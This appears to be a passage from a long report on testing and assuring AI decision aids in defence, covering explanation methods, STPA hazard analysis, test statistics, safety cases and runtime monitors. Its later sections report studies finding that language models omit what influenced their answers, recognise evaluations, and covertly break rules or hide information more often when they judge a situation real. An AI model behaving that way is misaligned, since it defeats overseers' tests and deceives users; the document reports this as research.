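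An operator often knows something the software doesn't, and an explanation helps her use that knowledge in a way an accuracy figure can't. Suppose the officer on the warship has just heard that a friendly jet with a dead radio is heading home. If she can see that track 31 ranked first largely because it didn't respond to radio calls, she can discount that part of the ranking. She can't tell from the ranking alone whether the software has already accounted for the jet. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives a planning example in which an operator sees that a plan respects three constraints, knows from intelligence reports that one of them doesn't matter, and instructs the software to ignore it.

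Explanations would also help afterwards. An investigator could trace a bad recommendation to the input that caused it, and a commander who must answer for a strike, sometimes legally, could give better grounds for it than the machine's ranking. These benefits depend on whether the explanation accurately reflects what the model did and whether people use it well. Only experiments with operators can show how people use explanations. Their accuracy depends on how engineers produce them, and the popular methods have quite different weaknesses.

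### DARPA's programme

Many defence researchers hold this view. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, for example, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) present a framework that relies on explanation to make models transparent to operators. The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice was DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its briefing for prospective contractors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), divided the problem into explainable models, the interface that presents an explanation, and the psychology of explanation.

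In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the work of eleven teams that built models and interfaces, and of another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied what makes an explanation satisfy a person. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged items to pursue. The user should be able to tell why the system gave one answer and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it.

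DARPA backed several technical approaches because it expected the most accurate kinds of model to be the hardest to explain. Some teams changed neural networks so that they learned features people could name. Others trained models with a readable structure, or fitted a simple model to the behaviour of an opaque one. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as a range of design options along this trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off with a "notional" graph, which does not show measured results.

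The programme's best decision was probably to judge explanations by their effect on people. Its evaluation plan compared users who were given explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce any. The measures included users' understanding of the system, task performance and satisfaction.

Turek's July 2021 DARPA briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarised user studies with 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which is the most important finding for the case for explanation. However, the briefing gives no effect sizes, and about 85% of the participants took part unsupervised, for example through an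 online platform, so the results are weak evidence about trained officers on watch.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a particular output. A version of the threat-ranking model might take only two inputs, speed and altitude, and produce scores from 0 to 100.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 20 |
| Fast | 30 | 90 |

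Track 31 is fast and low, so it scores 90. To divide that score, many engineers use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on it. The credit for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ].

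Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The result is a weighted average of how much the score rises when input *i* is added to each group.

With two inputs, both weights are one half. The model still needs some value for a missing input, so suppose the engineer fills the gap from a reference track, a patrol aircraft flying slowly at height. Then

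credit for speed = ½(30 − 10) + ½(90 − 20) = 45,

credit for altitude = ½(20 − 10) + ½(90 − 30) = 35.

The credits add up to 80, the gap between the scores of track 31 and the patrol aircraft. But an officer who saw "speed +45" might expect a fast track at high altitude to score 10 + 45 = 55, when the model gives it 30. Most of track 31's score comes from its being both fast and low, and the formula splits that joint effect equally between the two inputs.

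The choice of reference matters even more.

| Reference track | Its score | Credit for speed | Credit for altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol aircraft (slow, high) | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Airliner (fast, high) | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Helicopter (slow, low) | 20 | 70 | 0 |

All these answers are correct for the same model and track. Speed doesn't distinguish track 31 from an airliner, and altitude doesn't distinguish it from a helicopter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report its assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order). A bar chart on the officer's screen would therefore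 need a caption such as "compared with an airliner", which designers could easily leave out to save space.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Engineers can fill in a missing altitude from the reference track or from tracks that share the known speed, but the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. Speed and altitude are not independent in real air traffic, since few aircraft fly both fast and low. Using the reference track can therefore give the model combinations that were rare in its training data, for which its scores are unreliable. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces misleading SHAP scores to the standard choice of *v*.

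Correlated inputs can also make explanations unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change which input ranks first, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. After retraining, an officer could find that altitude had replaced speed as the main reason for a recommendation, even though the aid performed no better or worse.

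Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they need every group of inputs, and 20 inputs form about a million groups. In practice, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes, the software approximates them by comparing the case with a sample of background cases, and a different sample can give different numbers. An engineer looking for faults can repeat the calculation with several references and samples, but the officer has only 140 seconds.

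### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would change the recommendation. If the aid recommends firing when a track scores above 60, it could report that track 31 would score 30 if it flew high or 20 if it flew slowly, both below the threshold. This shows that the recommendation requires the track to be both low and fast, which the attributions hid. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also mentions the reverse, an explanation that identifies a group of inputs that is enough to preserve the output. In a model with more inputs, "fast and low" might be enough for track 31, whatever the other inputs were.

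Usually many changes would alter a recommendation, so designers have to decide which one to display. Telling an officer that a track would rank lower if it were slower is accurate but gives the officer nothing to do. Saying that it would rank lower if it answered the identification query is more useful, because the officer can send another query. Even then, the explanation describes how the model ranks the track, which may not match the actual threat. If an enemy could forge the reply, the model would rank a missile lower even though it was still a threat.

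An aid can instead show the officer similar past cases and what they turned out to be, so she can judge whether those cases are relevant. This might have exposed the blind spot for slow drones. When checking such a drone, she would see that its nearest matches were all helicopters and light aircraft, and might notice that they resembled it in speed but not in route. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from a British-American defence research alliance, reports that users preferred explanation by example for images, audio and sensor data. For text, they preferred a method that alters the input slightly and fits a simple local model to the results.

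Preference is weak evidence, though, and the developers choose how to measure similarity. A measure based only on speed and height would find reassuring matches for almost anything. Even a close match might prove little, because most of the warship's hostile examples were staged.

Turek's briefing describes a study in which a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm recognised a pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. This is progress in understanding the machine, but an officer who can predict that the aid will put track 31 first still needs to know whether the track is a missile.

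### Readable models, policy summaries and stated uncertainty

All these methods add an explanation to a model that people can't read. Developers can instead build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a points score. The four-cell table above is one such model. An officer with that table on a card would know more than she could learn from any of the attributions, and she would have no doubt that the explanation matched the model.

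Interpretable models can be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, but the loss depends on the data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that complex models often perform no better when the inputs are structured and meaningful. Speed, altitude and route are such inputs, so a ranking aid that uses them is a reasonable candidate for an interpretable model. The pixels of a radar image are not, and a points score may hide this difficulty if one of its inputs is a "probable identity" from an image classifier whose reasoning people can't follow. Patriot's rules were also readable, but that helped the investigators more than it helped the crew.

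Some learned decision aids choose actions over time, such as challenging a track again, waiting or proposing to fire. They follow a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A developer can train the policy by letting the software try actions in simulation and rewarding good results. A summary then describes how the policy generally behaves, perhaps with typical scenarios or a small decision tree that imitates the policy.

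Summaries of a policy are weakest on rare cases. A decision tree that matches the policy on 98% of 10,000 tracks differs from it on 200. If only 20 tracks are hostile, those 200 could include all of them. The policy may also have no clear strategy to summarise. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account by participants in DARPA's programme, reports that many learned agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain.

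A summary can still help testers find questions to investigate. In *Exploring Explainable Artificial Intelligence to aid Systems Engineers in Design and Evaluation*, Raz, Matsumoto and Costa (2022) applied SHAP to a learned policy that steered a simulated high-speed vehicle down from 30 kilometres to 3. Across 1,000 trajectories, altitude and speed influenced the steering most, while elapsed time and flight-path angle influenced it least. Yet the training reward depended partly on flight-path angle. A tester would want to know about this mismatch, although it isn't necessarily a fault, since the policy may have achieved good angles by other means.

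The system can also state how likely its output is to be wrong, which is a simpler question than explanation addresses. In DAIS, stated uncertainty complements explanation because users need to understand the gaps in the system's knowledge as well as what it covers. If the aid gives 100 tracks a 70% chance of being hostile, about 70 should turn out to be hostile. Testers can check this, but only for the mix of traffic they test. In the earlier example, 84% of the aid's flags were right in the exercise and 9% on patrol, so a display of "84%" would have been accurate in the exercise but badly misleading on patrol. The model could also give the slow drone a 2% chance of being hostile with no sign that the estimate is doubtful. Catching that requires a separate measure of how far a track lies from the training data.

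### From explanation to interface

Even with these methods, a designer must decide what to show on the screen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), offers a way to choose. It adapts a well-known account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Under the report's model, the designer provides information about the software to support each of these three steps.

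| Level | What the operator should learn | For track 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing | Challenge by radio once more, then fire |
| 2 | Why, and within what constraints | Low, fast, no reply; only the forward launcher can reach it |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Impact in 140 seconds; the challenge takes 20; identity unconfirmed |

The report illustrates each level with examples from unmanned vehicle control. A dashed line on a map marks a proposed route and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. Larger icons mark vehicles that can arrive sooner, and fainter ones mark vehicles poorly equipped for the task, so an operator can see at a glance why the software didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

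Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider showing uncertainty as ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, for example, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They also recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when the same odds are presented as losses. This advice is uncomfortable because a designer who picks wording for its effect on decisions is influencing the officer. Showing her the chances of both success and failure would be fairer.

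Chen and colleagues suggest that the system need not show every level at once, and that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short. This is a sensible way to limit workload, but it drops the reasons in the situation where the case for explanation seemed strongest. If the officer has time for only one reason, the system has to select it well. The 2018 paper also extended the model so that the software receives information about the operator's goals and reasoning.

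### Writing and verifying one requirement

"The aid shall explain its recommendations" is useless as a requirement, because almost any text would pass. An engineer working at level 2 might write this instead:

*When the aid places a track first, it shall display within one second one or two inputs which, if replaced by those of the reference airliner, would take the track out of the top three. If no such inputs exist, it shall display "no short reason".*

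This is a counterfactual requirement with a fixed reference and a limit on length, and meeting it takes little computation. With 20 inputs, the software can try all 210 replacements (20 single inputs and 190 pairs), whereas exact Shapley values would require evaluating about a million groups of inputs.

Testers can verify the displayed reasons without involving officers. They draw tracks at random from the stated operating conditions, together with the surrounding traffic, and record the reasons displayed. They then make the replacements, run the frozen model again and check whether the track leaves the top three. If 300 cases produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers should include tracks known to have no short reason, and insert a few false reasons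 to check that the test catches them. One likely fault is an update that replaces the ranking model but leaves the explanation software running the old version.

A pass shows that the displayed reasons are true of the model, but not that they are good reasons or that "low altitude" helps anyone at the console. Validation, at the top of the V, must check that, and Chen and colleagues provide a useful way to score it.

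| Recommendation | What the officer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes another mistake | Error |

The validation requirement could be that crews with the explanation show less misuse than crews using the same aid without it, and no more disuse or error. Error should be measured separately, because an officer who rejects a wrong target and then chooses another friendly aircraft would look suitably sceptical in a study that counted only acceptances and overrides. The requirement shouldn't demand higher trust, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a transparent display should lower trust in an unreliable system.

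The requirements for an explanation depend on who will use it. Turek's briefing distinguishes developers, who need fine detail, from end users, who need help with a decision, and regulators, who need to see that decisions were defensible. For an investigator, the engineer could require the aid to store every input, the model version and the reasons it displayed, so that someone can reproduce the ranking a year later. If the model learns in use, the aid would also have to save a copy of the model's parameters each time they change.

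### Written reasoning from a language model

A system that uses a language model still needs other ways to explain its recommendations, even though users can ask the model for its reasons. The model writes those reasons as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next words. Reasoning that it writes before the answer becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it, but that reasoning is not guaranteed to mention everything else that affected the answer.

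Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then picked A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the reason for the gap between what influences a model's answer and what it reports remains.

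If the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship mentioned weapons parts in her question, her wording could have acted as a hint of this kind, even though the chatbot's written reasoning discussed only the manifest. She could test for this much as the engineer tests the threat-ranking aid, by changing the suspected cause and running the model again. If the chatbot answered "machine parts" to a neutral question, its original explanation left out something important. She would have to ask each version several times because the answers vary between runs.

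A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its recommendation. If the model produces an argument that a route breaks a rule of doctrine and cites the paragraph, a planner can read the paragraph and decide whether the argument holds. Engineers can require a link from each factual claim to a source passage and have people check a sample. An investigator asking why the model chose the wrong cargo has a harder job, because even a sound argument may have had little to do with the choice.

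## The case for resting trust on tested and bounded behaviour

People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, because they had plenty of evidence of its effects. Alex John London (2019) used this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to argue that hospitals should judge opaque software mainly by its tested accuracy. Many safety and test engineers take the same view of decision aids. They think the officer with track 31 can manage without knowing why the aid ranked it as it did, provided she knows how often the aid ranks such tracks correctly and something warns her when a track is of a different kind.

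Nagy (2022), an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, draws a similar lesson from Pearl Harbor in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*. Nagy points out that people had predicted the attack, but the predictions failed because leaders did not trust them. An aid that forecasts something implausible will therefore need a record of success before anyone moves ships in response, even if its explanations are good.

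Defence engineers also answer the complaint that learned systems are too unpredictable to test by pointing out that aerospace and defence have used non-deterministic algorithms for decades. Three researchers at the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that works for the Pentagon, report this argument in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). They write that many systems engineers consider the worry about AI's novel risks overblown, "or more precisely misdirected". A radar tracker, for example, uses a non-deterministic algorithm to estimate which faint echo belongs to which aircraft, and engineers accept it on the basis of its measured error rate.

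The three researchers add that the community has no definitive answer yet. They think testers might treat a frozen model much like a traditional system at acceptance, though it may differ during design and after delivery. Their reasons are that physics tends to dampen a drone's unpredictable behaviour and that only trained operators handle its controls. These reasons apply less well to a threat list. The warship also has trained operators, but physics does not dampen changes in the list, so track 31 can jump from fourth to first in a single refresh.

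They also treat chatbots as a separate and harder case, since inexperienced people use them directly for many kinds of tasks. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that generative models change so constantly that testing a model once and deploying it for good is obsolete. It cites a benchmark on which leading models fabricate answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries. With a range that wide, a good result on one task is weak evidence of performance on the next, so testers have to state the task and the conditions first.

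### Operating conditions and hazards

For the warship's aid, the stated operating conditions might include up to 80 tracks, speeds from 60 to 1,200 metres per second, data-link reports no more than five seconds old, and six listed types of missile. Testers can find some of these limits by making conditions worse until the aid fails. SERC's report on its September 2025 workshop describes this kind of testing for software that learns by trial and error, with simulated problems such as failed sensors.

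The ship can measure speed, the number of tracks and the age of a report, but not whether an incoming missile is one of the six types. Software can flag a drone flying at 50 metres per second because that speed is outside the stated range. A new type of missile flying at 280 metres per second would pass the same check, even though it isn't one of the six types.

Engineers next ask how the aid could contribute to a disaster. Traditional methods mostly identify parts that might break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, identifies inadequate control instead, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from system safety, the field that includes STPA.

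The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here the loss of the ship or of any friendly or civilian aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. For each control action, they ask four questions. Although the aid only proposes and the officer decides, its proposals belong in the analysis because her decision depends on them.

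| How the action could be unsafe | The proposal to fire |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The aid does not propose firing at a real missile |
| It is present when it does harm | The aid proposes firing at a friendly jet with a dead radio |
| It comes at the wrong time | The aid proposes firing before the pilot has had time to answer a challenge |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The proposal stays on the screen after the track has turned away |

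The analysts write out the second row with its context: *the aid proposes firing at a silent track while a friendly aircraft with a failed radio is due in the same sector*. Then they look for possible causes. Perhaps nearly every silent track in the training exercises was hostile, so the model learned to treat silence as strong evidence of a threat. Perhaps news of the failed radio came by voice and the aid has no field for entering it. Someone may have typed it into the air plan, which the aid reads only every ten minutes. Or the officer may know about the aircraft but assume that the aid has allowed for it.

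Only the first of these causes lies in the learned model, so a more accurate model would not remove the other three. Each of the four leads to a requirement. The training and test data must include silent friendly aircraft. The officer must be able to mark a sector where a silent friendly aircraft is due. The screen must show the age of the air plan and whether the aid has used the officer's mark. The analysts might add that the aid must not propose firing on silence alone in a marked sector. But this rule could delay a proposal against a real missile flying through that sector, so they would have to recheck the first row with the rule in place.

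STPA gives no probabilities, and its analysts can find only the failures they think of. But it covers parts of the system that a test of the model cannot. At SERC's workshop, Elena Charnetzki of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, presented an STPA of a language model that searches documents for intelligence analysts. Her team traced failures through the whole workflow and concluded that an evaluation must cover people's ability to detect errors as well as the model's performance. In the case of the Chinese ship, an analysis like this would have had to consider the step where the analyst put a chatbot's answer into the standard report format.

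### Requirements for the data

Training data partly serve as a specification, so they need requirements of their own. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, list ways in which data can make a tactical aid fail, including missing scenarios, too few unusual ones, corruption and wrong labels. They also ask whether there is a criterion for how much training data is enough, but do not offer one. The question is hard because, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, no practical dataset can cover every possible event.

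The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), at least divides the problem up by asking for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the warship, relevant data could mean tracks from the radar fitted to that ship. Balanced data could include enough silent friendly aircraft that silence alone doesn't indicate hostility. For accuracy, the labels should come from a reconstruction after each exercise, never from what the crew believed at the time.

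If a system is tested under six conditions, such as weather, missile type and civilian traffic, each with four settings, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations. Few navies could stage them all. However, there are only 240 pairs of settings from different conditions, and each scenario covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair. These would expose a fault triggered by fog and one particular missile type, but might miss a fault that also requires a crowded airway.

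### What a clean test record proves

Not all developers test systematically. Akond Rahman of Auburn University told SERC's workshop that 76% of 278 open-source Python projects using supervised learning had no test cases. These projects were not weapons programmes, but defence developers may well build on open-source code.

Suppose that testers do run *n* independent trials of the aid, each with one incoming missile, and the aid puts the missile in the top three every time. As with the 300 checks of displayed reasons, the bound comes from the chance of a clean record, here (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true probability of a miss. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

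(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss. Each miss increases the number of trials needed.

| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
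| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

A navy that launched ten target missiles a week would need almost six years to run 3,000 trials. The bound also applies only to the mix of missiles in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 trials used the enemy's newest missile, the bound for that missile is 3/60, or 5%.

Testers need a separate test for wrong proposals to fire, and it may have to be far larger. To show a rate below one in 41,000, the number of coalition sorties in the Patriot case, they would need about 123,000 friendly flights without an error. Nobody will fly that many for a test, but recordings of real air traffic and simulation can supply enough cases, with some loss of realism.

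The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which staged trials rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 missile tracks come from 30 exercises with 100 tracks each. Within an exercise, the tracks share the weather, the radar settings and the target drones. If the tracks in each exercise always succeeded or failed together, the navy would effectively have 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between tracks in the same exercise cuts the effective number to roughly 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 275, and raises the bound to about 1.1%. Readers cannot see this effect if a report gives only the number of tracks.

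Simulation has a related weakness. If the engineers who wrote the simulator and the people who built the training set used the same intelligence estimate of an enemy missile, a mistake in the estimate will affect both. The aid will then do very well in tests against a simulated missile that differs from the real one.

Even a perfect random sample of tracks would not show how often the aid will miss against an enemy, because a miss rate is an average over the tracks that testers drew, and an enemy chooses his own. If the aid fails on only one flight profile in 2,000 and the enemy discovers which, he can use that profile for nearly all of his missiles. Clinical trials of a painkiller don't face this problem, because headaches don't change in response to the results.

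Testers can respond by searching for failures. Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems described to the SERC workshop a method in which an optimisation program runs a model, identifies which changes bring it closer to unsafe behaviour, and concentrates the next tests there. The method maps the boundary between safe and unsafe cases without examining the inside of the model. For the warship, the program could vary a missile's speed, height and approach angle until the missile drops out of the top three. But a search that finds no failures doesn't provide a failure rate, because its trials are not random, and it covers only the tactics the simulator can represent. Testers need random trials to estimate the failure rate and the search to find weak spots, and should report the two sets of results separately.

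### A nine-stage process for course-of-action aids

A planning aid is harder to test than a ranking, because nobody can say for certain which plan was right. In work published by the Naval Postgraduate School, Nagy proposes building the aid's record in wargames and equipment tests before anyone uses it in combat. He breaks every plan into chains of an event, an action and the event that follows. An event consists of many facts about the world, such as whether a runway is usable, each coded as 1 or 0. An enemy attacks to turn a 1 that the plan needs into a 0.

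The first seven stages take place in wargames. Developers automate the moves of the pieces (stage 1) and record the starting position and the goal (stage 2). The aid then looks for the best plan without an opponent (stage 3) and with one (stage 4). In stage 5 it repeats the work from the opponent's side, with each side knowing only what its own intelligence has gathered. In stage 6 the aid acts as umpire, with full knowledge of both sides, and reruns the game with variations. In stage 7 it compares what each side believed with the truth and counts how often anyone attacked each fact. Planners overlook weaknesses such as a fuel depot that nobody attacked but whose loss would ruin the plan.

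In stage 8 the aid writes test scripts for real equipment, and the results correct its assumptions about what that equipment can do. The aid goes into service in stage 9 only when wargamers and test engineers both agree. It then offers a standard plan and a more resilient one that should still work if the enemy achieves surprise.

Nagy acknowledges the limits of this approach. He quotes Admiral Nimitz, who said that prewar games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks, and he still wants human oversight wherever lives are at stake. A more serious difficulty is that the same aid plays both sides, umpires the games and writes the test scripts. If its estimate of how quickly ships can reload is wrong, the error may affect both its plans and its verdicts on them. Live tests could catch an error about reloading, but probably not one about how an enemy commander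 thinks. A navy that adopted the process would want independent umpires for at least a sample of the games. Nagy describes the design and mentions a prototype, but reports no results from the full process.

### Arguing the safety case

Test results give a reason for trust only when someone argues from them. Britain's defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, calls for contractors to make that argument in a safety case. AMLAS sets out how to argue the part about a learned model, mainly for models trained on labelled data before delivery.

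| AMLAS stage | What engineers would have to show for the threat-ranking aid |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which of the hazards the ranking model can contribute to, and under which operating conditions |
| Safety requirements | The highest acceptable rates of missed missiles and wrong proposals, including with noisy radar |
| Data | Why the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough |
| Learning | Why they chose this type of model, and how it did in the developers' own tests |
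| Verification | That it meets the requirements on data the developers have never seen |
| Deployment | That it still does so aboard ship, where the crew logs its errors |

Writing the argument down gives critics specific claims to challenge. Suppose the verification claim rests on 3,000 simulated missiles, and the claim that the simulator is realistic rests on 12 live firings. A reviewer can see at once that the argument depends mostly on the 12 firings, whereas a test report might show her only the 3,000 passes.

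A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service must be safe. People could easily make the same assumption about a popular decision aid.

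Language models now pose another risk to the evidence. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, told SERC's workshop that his office was building tools to help developers assemble assurance cases. He said it also used language models to score benchmarks, and acknowledged that this carries methodological risks. Shi Feng of George Washington University reported one of them at the same event: models used as judges can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. In INCOSE's special issue, Tyler Cody and Peter Beling ask whether AI-generated tests explore the operating conditions or merely restate normal behaviour. If one model writes the tests and a closely related model scores the answers, even a long assurance case may contain very little independent evidence.

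### Monitors, fallbacks and self-checking

A runtime monitor limits the damage when testers have missed something. At SERC's workshop, Matthew Harris of SAIF Autonomy described live trials in which a language model controlled a drone while an independent safety module checked for breaches, such as leaving the permitted area. According to the workshop report, the module could predict and prevent violations in real time. The US Air Force has used the same idea since 2014 in the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which has saved at least ten pilots. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over and pulls up, regardless of who or what is flying.

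Both examples have a boundary that software can measure and an action that is nearly always safe. The officer with track 31 has neither, because software can't measure whether the track is a friendly jet, and both firing and holding fire could kill people. A monitor for her decision aid can therefore make only more limited checks.

It could compare every track with the stated operating conditions, which would catch the drone flying at 50 metres per second. It could also enforce a written rule that any low track able to reach the ship within three minutes must appear in the top three. Engineers can verify that rule by reading it, and it would keep track 31 in the top three whatever the learned model did, as long as no more than three tracks qualified at once. In a larger raid, the list would have to grow. If a check fails, the aid could list tracks by time of arrival instead and clearly notify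 the operator that the learned ranking is off.

The checks have drawbacks. If a check wrongly trips on 1% of tracks, a picture with 40 tracks has about a one in three chance of at least one false warning (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The officer might soon ignore the warnings. The fallback also removes the ranking when the situation is strange, which is probably when she needs it most, so crews would have to practise without it.

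Engineers can also bound a system's behaviour by giving its learned components less to do. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, observe that engineers can't inspect machine learning as easily as ordinary code, and so have had to reduce the autonomy of learned components. They propose a more rigorous analysis of how the parts depend on each other, hoping to improve on this approach.

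The Naval Postgraduate School's work takes a different approach called "metacognition", which Johnson and colleagues define as self-diagnosis by the AI to recognise and address failure modes. They group it with human override as a measure for failing safely. Their other groups of measures are designs that reduce uncertainty from the start, safety margins gained through well-validated data and enough training, and safeguards during operation such as audits. They also envisage a system that notices when an operator is tired, inattentive or misusing it.

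One simple form of self-diagnosis is to train five copies of the ranking model from different starting points and warn the officer when their rankings differ, which is often a sign of an unfamiliar case. But all five would share the same gap in their training data, so they might well all rate the slow attack drone as harmless. The separate speed check would catch it. This is a good reason to use self-diagnosis in addition to an independent monitor, not in place of one.

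Johnson and colleagues also want the system to use its self-knowledge for "self-healing". This fits the safety case if the system switches to a backup that engineers have already tested. If the model alters its own parameters, however, the crew would be using an untested model. Johnson and colleagues call for more research on all these measures and report no trial of metacognition with a crew.

### What American and British rules require

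The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Elizabeth Mezzacappa, an Army researcher, told SERC's workshop that the challenge is to turn "appropriate levels of human judgement" into requirements that testers can measure. The directive covers weapons, so an aid that only ranks threats or drafts plans may fall outside it unless it is part of a weapon system.

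A Pentagon manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly. It applies to programmes overseen by the Pentagon's independent test office, which has since lost much of its staff, and calls for testing under realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. A guidebook for earlier, developmental testing followed in February 2025, but it is not binding. According to SERC's workshop report, the Pentagon has preferred to reinterpret its existing safety and cybersecurity requirements for AI instead of writing new ones.

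Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), has a wider scope because it covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, not only in weapons. It requires senior officers who are accountable for responsible AI, ethical risk assessments with higher-level approval for riskier projects, and assurance throughout a system's life. The warship's decision aid would clearly fall under it.

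None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate or a number of trials. That is reasonable, since a logistics aid and a threat-ranking aid shouldn't have to meet the same standards. But it leaves each programme to choose its own, and a programme that is running late has a reason to choose standards that are easy to meet.

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation from test results assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. There is reason to doubt this for some recent language models, which can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

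Recognising a test also appears to change how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert rule-breaking, such as a model hiding information from its users. Models did this less often when they identified the situation as a test in their written reasoning, and more often when they treated it as real. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the results suggested that recognising the test was part of the cause.

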